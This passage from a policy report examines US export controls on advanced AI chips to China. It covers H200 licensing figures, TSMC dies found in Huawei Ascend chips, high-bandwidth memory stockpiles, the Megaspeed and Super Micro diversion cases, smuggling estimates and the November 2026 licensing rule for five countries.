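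A tariff also depends on the value declared at customs, which may differ from the final price. If the two were equal, the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026, would have brought the government $600 million.

### Licenses and deliveries

The fullest figures on licenses come from BIS records. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published them on November 19, 2026, using a power under the Export Control Reform Act, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More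 Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals run from December 2025 through May 2026 and that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped."

Earlier news reports had put each buyer's allowance at 75,000 chips or at up to 100,000. The records show that BIS allowed Alibaba 75,000 and Tencent and its subsidiaries 150,000. Tencent's total is twice Alibaba's, so it may have received two allowances of 75,000. The 100,000 figure comes from a Financial Times report about ByteDance and Tencent, summarized in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), and is harder to reconcile with Tencent's 150,000. The two figures may count different things, since the newspaper referred only to H200s and wrote in August, while the records include AMD chips and end in May.

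On July 14, 2026, Kessler told Mast's committee that H200 shipments to mainland China and Hong Kong had so far been "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By mid-August, according to the Financial Times report, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland.

| Stage | Number of chips | Origin of the figure |
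|---|---|---|
| Companies applied to export | 3.4 million, Nvidia and AMD | House committee |
| BIS approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868, Nvidia and AMD | BIS records |
| Beijing might admit, as of July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 H200s | The Information |
| ByteDance and Tencent received by August | About 10,000 H200s each | Financial Times, two unnamed people |
| In storage in Hong Kong, early November | About 600,000 H200s | Reuters, two unnamed people |

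### Why Beijing was the tighter limit

Washington had approved several times as many chips as Beijing was willing to let in. In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should give priority to Chinese processors for inference, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. The division makes sense for a government that wants to build up its own chip industry. Nvidia's hardware and software are hardest to replace in training, so developers get H200s where they need them most, while Huawei and its Chinese competitors keep the growing market for running finished models.

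Prices suggest that H200s were scarce in mainland China because of Beijing's policy, not because buyers had lost interest. By the end of October, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, according to one of Reuters' sources. That was about three times the price a year earlier. Three people told Reuters that small quantities were reaching the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Servers with Blackwell chips, which have no licensed route into China, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion.

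The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong also comes from this report, where Reuters attributes it to two unnamed people. Nvidia and the Hong Kong government did not respond to Reuters' questions. Reuters repeated the number on November 18, in the article about Nvidia's halt carried by AsiaOne, but cited its own earlier reporting, so the second article does not independently confirm the figure.

The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kessler's testimony implies that nearly all of them would have arrived after the middle of July. The $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned in the quarter to October 25 would have paid for all 600,000 only if they sold for $4,000 each. At a more plausible $25,000 each, it would have paid for 96,000. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stock as sold, or the sources may have overestimated its size. The report is good evidence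 that many chips were waiting in Hong Kong, but weaker evidence of how many.

Companies can hold H200s in Hong Kong without Beijing's import approval, because Hong Kong is a separate customs territory and the approval applies only when chips cross to the mainland. Shipping them to Hong Kong still requires a US license, because American export law has treated the city as part of China since 2020. According to the Financial Times report, Chinese regulators told companies that they could ship H200s to Hong Kong but preferred that they keep most of them off the mainland.

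The American rule leaves Chinese companies few places other than Hong Kong to put the chips. BIS presumes denial of licenses for their data centers in Singapore or Malaysia, and Beijing does not want the chips in Shanghai. Hong Kong is acceptable to both governments, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the city cannot power the chips that have to stay there. Each H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

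Washington has already made its decision about any licensed chip in Hong Kong. If the approved buyer moves the chip to a data center in Shenzhen, the move is not a reexport, because American law treats Hong Kong and the mainland as one country. It is an in-country transfer only if the chip's user or use changes. BIS could prevent the move only through a condition in the license or by revoking the license. If the figure of 600,000 is right, the stock has about four times the combined TPP of the roughly one million H20s that Chinese companies bought before the first license requirement, and Beijing could admit it at any time.

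### How BIS reviewed the buyers

Because Beijing held back the chips, the American conditions have barely been tested in practice. Reporting on the approvals suggests that BIS did not always apply the conditions strictly. The Commerce Department cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company with an empty office and ties to the blacklisted investment firm Wise Road, to assemble H200 servers, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). The licensing policy requires every buyer to describe its physical security, so an empty office should be easy to discover.

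The Commerce Department's BIS also approved sales to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, Inquisitr reports. These approvals are less clearly a breach of the rule, because the Defense Department's list mainly affects its own purchasing and the EAR define military end users separately. Some of the companies were also added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses.

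In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pushed BIS staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to a summary by Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. The summary includes no reply from the Commerce Department. Kessler's public defense of the policy remains the one he gave in January, that controlled sales strengthen American technology.

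The allegation matters because case-by-case review depends heavily on the reviewers' judgment. The EAR set no limit on the number of chips per buyer and no standard for an adequate customer check. The Defense, State and Energy departments normally review these applications alongside BIS, and their objections are one of the few restraints on an official who wants to approve an application.

### Where licensing stood in December 2026

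Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips in November and left Chinese data-center revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The company made that decision itself, and BIS does not appear to have suspended H200 licensing or changed the January policy by early December. None of the four parts of the November 2026 rule deals with licensed sales to buyers in China.

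Congress may still step in through a bill, sponsored by Mast with fifteen Republican co-sponsors, that would give it a say over such exports. ArcaMax reports that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post arguing that the bill would constrain the president. An export license is usually valid for four years, so unless Congress or BIS acts, the approvals already granted could outlast Nvidia's halt by years.

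## Chips made in Taiwan for Chinese designers: TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

A ban on selling finished American chips such as the H20 and H200 does not stop a Chinese company from designing its own AI chip and paying a foreign factory to make it. The United States cut Huawei off from foreign chip plants in September 2020, but Huawei still got much of the silicon for its best AI chips from TSMC in Taiwan, through orders that another Chinese company, Sophgo, placed in 2024.

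### What the foundry and the packager know

Three kinds of company usually work on an advanced chip. A designer, such as Nvidia or Huawei, works out the circuits. A foundry, such as TSMC, prints them on silicon wafers, which are cut into rectangles called dies. A packaging company then mounts one or more dies on a base, often with memory beside them, and tests the result. Some foundries also do packaging, but the designer can have its dies packaged elsewhere.

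A foundry knows a die's size and manufacturing process but may not know what the die can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that contracts can forbid a foundry to analyze a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge even from the file. The foundry also can't see what happens after the die leaves, so a customer could order a die that looks harmless and have a packager build it into a much more powerful chip. The packager sees the finished chip but also relies largely on the customer's word about who will use it.

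In October 2023, BIS told foundries that a product containing more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory was a warning sign they had to investigate before shipping. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors, which the warning sign did not cover, could also exceed the limits in 3A090.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die from TSMC. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, which summarizes reporting by Reuters. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, and TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that Sophgo denied having had any business with Huawei.

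Sophgo was a believable customer. It designed AI chips for tasks such as video analysis, and heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* links it to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines whose head reportedly co-founded Sophgo. Bitmain depended on TSMC, so it had a lot to lose from a breach of the rules. Because Sophgo had products of its own, it gave a foundry less reason for suspicion than an empty shell would, although the research group Epoch AI calls it a shell company.

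Sophgo was not on the Entity List in 2024, so TSMC could make chips for it as long as they stayed under the limits in 3A090. The die Sophgo ordered was well above the TPP limit of 4,800, so it needed a license for China whoever the customer was. Huawei's later 910C combines two such dies and has a TPP of about 12,800, or 6,400 per die. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't set to ban Huawei intermediary Sophgo over AI chip supplies* describes the die as a Huawei design, which means the order also got around the Entity List.

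The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee that studies competition with China, puts the number of dies at nearly three million. Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million. The two estimates are consistent, although they may share a source. Each die measures about 665 square millimeters, so a standard wafer holds about 80. Three million dies would fill at least 37,500 wafers, so $500 million works out to at most about $13,300 per wafer, a plausible price for TSMC's 7-nanometer process.

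Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei had sold 600,000 910B chips and 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Those chips would contain about 2.4 million dies, one in each 910B and two in each 910C. TSMC's dies alone could have gone into nearly all of these chips, even if a fifth had failed in packaging. China's leading foundry, SMIC, also made some of the dies, but TechInsights was still finding TSMC's in several 910C samples a year later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

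Huawei already had the dies when BIS put Sophgo and companies linked to it on the Entity List in January 2025. They were among 27 additions, two of them in Singapore, described in South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025). The House committee reports that TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion. TSMC also dropped other customers over similar concerns and became involved in disputes about how to classify other Chinese AI chips, such as Enflame's S60.

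### The presumption of January 2025

BIS issued its rule on foundry due diligence the same month. The rule covers every logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer or finer process, or with three-dimensional transistors, including many ordinary chips as well as AI chips. A foundry or packager that wants to export such a chip must presume that it is a data-center chip under 3A090.a, and needs the same license as for an H100 unless it overcomes the presumption.

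It can do so first by pointing to the designer. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. A foundry may accept these designers' own statements about performance. A second group, "authorized" designers, did not have to be on the list, but they needed headquarters in Taiwan or one of a set of mostly allied countries, and no parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. They also had to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry passes on to BIS every quarter. BIS planned that from April 13, 2026, a designer would have this status only for 180 days after applying for approval. A few days before that date, a rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed the change.

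For any other designer, the foundry could rely on a count of transistors in the finished package. BIS counts them by formula:

approximated transistor count = transistors per square millimeter that the process can print × area of the die in square millimeters

The transistor counts for the dies in a package are added together. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimeter, so a die reaches 30 billion transistors at 134 square millimeters, about a sixth of the H100's area. The foundry knows both the density and the die area, so it can calculate the count without trusting the customer or opening the design file.

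The foundry could overcome the presumption by packaging the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attesting that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. One of 24 approved packaging companies could also do the work and make the same attestation. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. These requirements prevent a customer from sending small dies to an unknown packager to be combined.

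Companies headquartered in China could not become approved or authorized designers, because BIS thought they might be pressured to give foundries false information. But they could still qualify through the transistor count. The House committee calls this a fundamental flaw, since a Chinese designer could stay just under the count, leave out high-bandwidth memory and still exceed the performance limits.

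A rough calculation supports the committee. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, so a chip of the same design with 30 billion would have a TPP of about 5,900. BIS's formula tends to overestimate transistor counts, so the actual figure would be somewhat lower. Even so, 3A090.a would cover the chip, because its performance density would be far above 5.92, and the TPP threshold at that density is only 1,600. Exporting it to China would still require a license, but the foundry would no longer have to presume that one was needed and would again depend on what the customer told it.

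### What the November 2026 rule removed

The November 2026 rule narrows these options for designers in places where AI chips need a license. Those places now include China, Malaysia and the four other countries that the rule added. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the change as a way to oversee companies that seek advanced production in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects only designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and it depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

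The main loss is the route through an approved packager. BIS has sharply restricted it to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in South Korea's Electronic Times. Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies used this route to handle orders from third-country designers quickly, and the report describes fears that they will lose business.

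An honest designer in Malaysia can apply for approval, but a company headquartered in China can't, so its foundry is now much more likely to need a license. A front company in Taiwan could still pass as an authorized designer if its Chinese parent stayed hidden, and detecting it would then depend on the foundry's questionnaire and the quarterly reports.

### High-bandwidth memory

Huawei had millions of TSMC dies in stock, but its next problem was getting enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them. HBM is a stack of memory dies placed beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Ordinary memory sits farther away and has far fewer connections, so it lacks the bandwidth that made the H20 good at running models. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate HBM production outside China.

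The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate product in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), more than two years after it restricted AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each in the last months of 2024, before the control took effect.

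Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million. A 910B needs four stacks and a 910C eight. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 300,000 of the first and 610,000 of the second from late 2024 through 2025, and that a fifth of the memory was lost in packaging:

(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks.

That left 2.8 million HBM stacks, enough to make another 280,000 of the 910C chips in 2026. So a few months of buying supplied most of the HBM for about two years of production. But most of Huawei's share was an older type that does not suit its newest chip, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

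Smuggling has probably added to the supply, but nobody knows by how much. Epoch AI bases its estimate, which it calls highly speculative, on unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory.

Huawei has designed its current chips around the shortage of HBM. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR, which has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, probably uses cheaper memory instead of HBM. Huawei intends it for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answers.

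### What China can make itself

Chinese foundries depend on imported machines, which the United States and its allies control less tightly than AI chips. The strictest control dates from 2019, when the Dutch government agreed to keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. Many older machines are barred only from certain Chinese plants. China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from major foreign equipment makers, the House committee found, and its share of the Dutch company ASML's sales of older deep-ultraviolet machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. Once a machine is in China, American inspectors need Chinese permission to visit it, which can take months. There are also gaps in the controls on parts and servicing. The committee cites a Financial Times report that Chinese plants had used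 second-hand components and outside engineers to improve older ASML machines well enough to keep making 7-nanometer chips. Export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding dies on top of one another, a technique Huawei plans to rely on after 2030.

These machines let SMIC make AI chips, but with more waste than TSMC. A single defect can ruin a die, so the share of working dies falls quickly as die area grows. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter dies work. At the same defect rate, about 18 percent of dies the size of the 910C's would work, compared with 35 percent of 400-square-millimeter dies. Huawei chose a die of about 400 square millimeters for the Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC than the 910C does.

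Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with memory from these sources.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Memory other than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM stockpiled in 2024, stretched by smuggling in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Together these chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in the same year. Each Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, so the chips with Chinese memory account for about 500,000 of the 880,000. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

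American officials thought Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Epoch AI puts the figure at 800,000. TSMC's dies may explain part of the difference, if the officials were estimating only what Chinese plants could make and Epoch AI was counting everything Huawei assembled.

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips were inside. They estimated that about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B would be in operation by November 2026, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The range is wide because there is no independent count of the chips. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity,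 far above even the top of the range.

Horinger is also weaker evidence of Chinese manufacturing capacity than its size suggests. Nearly all its chips are of a type in which TechInsights found Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. As Huawei's stocks of these foreign parts run out, its output will depend increasingly on SMIC and on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which Epoch AI expects to raise its HBM production sharply by 2028.

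Until then, American licensing decisions can matter more than Chinese factories. The 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved for China by May 2026 have about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei is likely to make this year. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

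## Chips diverted through third countries: Megaspeed and the smuggling cases

Chinese developers have also obtained Nvidia chips without a license, including Blackwell chips, which Washington does not let Nvidia sell to China. In most known cases, a company outside China buys the chips, supposedly for its own use, and then it or a broker sends them to China. Until November 2026, a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia needed no license for an advanced chip unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another restricted country. Reexporting the chip to China did require a license, but by then the chip was in a foreign warehouse, and American officials depended largely on sellers, buyers and local police to find out where it went.

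### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. It split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023 and quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that journalists who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday found two employees.

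Most of Megaspeed's chips came from Aivres Systems, a California company owned by the Chinese server maker Inspur. The United States has sanctioned Inspur for supplying the Chinese military, but Tom's Hardware explains that Aivres, as an American company, could lawfully buy from Nvidia and resell within the export rules. Nvidia's sale to Aivres was not an export because it took place inside the United States. Aivres then exported the servers to Southeast Asia, where the customer was, on paper, Singaporean.

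Reports give several sums for Megaspeed, which measure different things. The New York Times' figure of nearly $2 billion is for Nvidia products that the Malaysian subsidiary bought soon after it opened. The larger figure of $4.6 billion is for all the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported up to November 2025, which contained at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia's staff went through Megaspeed's sites and cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That leaves 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI values them at about $1.7 billion, which is also what they would cost at the average price of the imports:

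$4.6 billion × 50,000 ÷ 136,000 ≈ $1.7 billion.

Investigators suspect that some or all of the missing chips went to China. The shortfall alone does not prove this, because the chips could have been in transit, in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. An October 2025 letter about the case from Senator Cotton's office mentions a Malaysian data center where American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of the missing chips.

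Megaspeed's purchases needed licenses if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, found a network of owners who may have ties to China, but the study does not confirm those ties.

If the chips did stay in Malaysia and Indonesia, Megaspeed could have rented Chinese customers remote access to them, which the export rules generally allowed before November 2026. A company that bought chips for this purpose would have looked much like a smuggler from outside, since both would have Chinese connections and far more hardware than local demand could explain.

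Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and told reporters it conducted "lawful business," according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion, Thairath Online reports. As of November 11, 2026, prosecutors had not publicly charged either company.

### The stalled inquiry

The Commerce and Justice departments gave the official account in a joint statement, published by the Department of Justice (2026) on November 17. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department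 then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, later told lawmakers that American authorities had already asked for records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). So the broad request came about half a year after the first.

Accounts differ on what happened after June 2025. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) compares the official statement with reports in The New York Times and Bloomberg that Commerce's inquiry was halted or handed over after Teter contacted investigators in August 2025. The Commerce and Justice Departments describe the handover as the normal step after an inspection. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) partly supports both accounts, reporting that Commerce did pause its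 inquiry, but at the Justice Department's request. Agencies often pause inquiries to avoid interfering with a criminal case. This does not settle whether Nvidia's call had any effect, and two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, have asked Commerce for its records of contacts with the company.

A criminal investigation would not have stopped BIS from putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, because a listing requires a finding of risk, not proof of a crime. BIS took 17 months after the inspection to list the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department, saying other departments had pushed for a listing. President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as being careful not to upset China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Pressure grew in November 2026,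 when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over a relationship with Alice Huang, who had left Megaspeed in 2025.

On November 23, 2026, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Most of the six are Megaspeed affiliates, but one, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). All seven now need a license for anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume denial. BIS cites a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but does not state that any diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

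Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing blocks AI chips. BIS often adds a footnote to such entries that extends them to foreign-made goods produced with American technology, but these entries lack it. BIS replied that the footnote was unnecessary because its existing rules already cover advanced chips made anywhere. BIS appears to be right about chips in 3A090, since the foreign direct product rule for AI chips applies worldwide. The footnote could still matter for weaker chips that fall below the 3A090 limits. If one is shipped directly from a Taiwanese plant to Malaysia, it may not be subject to the EAR, in which case the listing would not cover it.

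### Routes in the other cases

C4ADS looked for restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 such chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as part of much larger contracts with little-known suppliers. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025. The shipments averaged $268,000, enough to buy about ten H100s at $25,000 each. C4ADS treats Megaspeed's ownership as a third pathway.

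The universities and the 50 shipments together account for only about $15 million. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so the true total is almost certainly higher. The records are more useful for showing who buys the chips and how than for measuring the size of the trade.

The largest criminal case concerns servers made by Super Micro, an American company. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees, including an executive, of arranging the sale of $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, called Company-1 in the indictment. According to the indictment, Company-1 had no room to store or use so many servers, and brokers working with the defendants diverted most of them to China. The often-quoted $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought. The indictment gives a value for the diverted servers only for April and May 2025, when $510 million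 worth reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of Company-1's purchases were diverted, and concludes that Company-1 and Megaspeed are probably different companies.

Smaller American cases involved similar methods. In November 2025, federal agents arrested four men over chips that allegedly went from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). A plea deal in the case of the company Hao Global is evidence that 1,776 H100s reached China.

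In early 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading Dell and Super Micro about who would use servers shipped to Malaysia. Investigators were trying to find out whether the servers had gone on to another country, according to Fortune (2025). The charge was fraud because Singapore's courts do not enforce American export rules.

Two cases account for much of the known total in Epoch AI's April 2026 list of chip diversion cases. The list measures computing power in H100 equivalents, so a chip faster than the H100 counts as more than one.

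| Case | Chips | H100 equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | About 80,000 | 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Press reports of missing chips |
| Singapore fraud case | About 15,600 | 15,600 | Charges in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | 1,600 | US charges |
| Janford Realtor (the four arrests) | 400 | 126 | US charges |
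| Brokers and small sellers | About 9,300 | About 9,300 | Journalists' interviews |

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of the total of about 282,000 H100 equivalents. The guilty plea covers less than 1 percent of that total. Between the start of the Trump administration and November 2026, the Justice Department charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. Its statement does not include the number of convictions.

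### Estimating how many chips reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers work from the cases they know about or from the market where the chips end up.

Epoch AI's first method starts with the alleged diversions, reduces them for claims that may be false and shipments that may not have arrived, and then scales the result up for undetected cases. This last step affects the estimate most. Suppose 150,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents reached China. If investigators and journalists had detected 80 percent of all smuggling, the true total would be about 190,000. At 25 percent, Epoch AI's middle assumption, it would be 600,000, and at 10 percent it would be 1.5 million. Epoch AI based the middle value partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its full calculation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

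A detection rate of 25 percent implies that for every chip in a known scheme, three more went through unknown ones. Since two large cases dominate the known total, this would probably require several undetected schemes of similar size. That is possible because the Super Micro indictment came long after BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1, so other investigations may still be secret. But very large schemes leave more evidence than small ones, which would raise the detection rate by volume.

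The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have restricted chips. Sellers can advertise fairly openly because the trade is legal in China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each with annual sales of between 204 and 12,000 chips. With the middle values of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, the result is

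75 sellers × 1,565 chips ≈ 117,000 chips.

Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers imported without a dealer. This method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100 equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, developed the seller method. They estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate, published in 2026, is 660,000 H100 equivalents through the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the AI computing power in China and three-quarters of what Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output. A ChinaTalk analyst arrived at 452,000. The three estimates are close but only partly independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much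 of its seller model from CNAS.

Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is a large amount of smuggling. At the high end, smuggling would have supplied more of China's AI computing power than legal imports and domestic production combined, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the low end.

### Licenses for five countries

The November 2026 rule now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is, unless the buyer qualifies for the exclusion for American companies. BIS reviews applications case by case. Under this rule, it would have reviewed a purchase like Megaspeed's before the chips left the seller. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, and BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter export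 rules.

The exclusion covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter reports the shipments. Morrison Foerster notes that the exclusion depends on the final recipient or user, so a Malaysian buyer does not qualify by buying from an American seller. An American cloud company can keep building data centers in Malaysia without waiting for licenses, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exclusion is based on the idea that American companies are easier to supervise and punish. But several of the prosecutions involved companies and employees in the United States, and a smuggler could set up an American company to qualify. BIS would then have to detect the scheme from the reports.

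A license requirement also does little to stop people who were already lying. In the Alabama case, the chips allegedly went to China, and exports there had required a license all along. Smugglers can also switch to other countries, such as India, which is one of the three transit countries in C4ADS's shipment data but is not among the five countries.

Southeast Asian governments had begun to act earlier. The United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and in March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister announced a task force to tighten the rules, according to Fortune (2025). Later that year, the ministry told The New York Times that it had strengthened its oversight of AI chip exports.

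### Inspectors and location checks

BIS now has more applications to review and more shipments to follow. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether BIS can enforce the new requirement. As late as 2025, the agency had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. One officer can visit a data center and count servers, but cannot return to every buyer in the region every few months. In the Megaspeed case, the most detailed public count of the chips came from Nvidia, which had sold many of them. The Commerce Department points to its penalties for export violations, which it says are 18 times the level under the Biden administration. But penalties depend on a few large cases and are a poor measure of how many shipments anyone inspects.

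Chips could report some of this information themselves. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require makers to give advanced chips a way to verify their location. One method measures how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the time sets a maximum distance:

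maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

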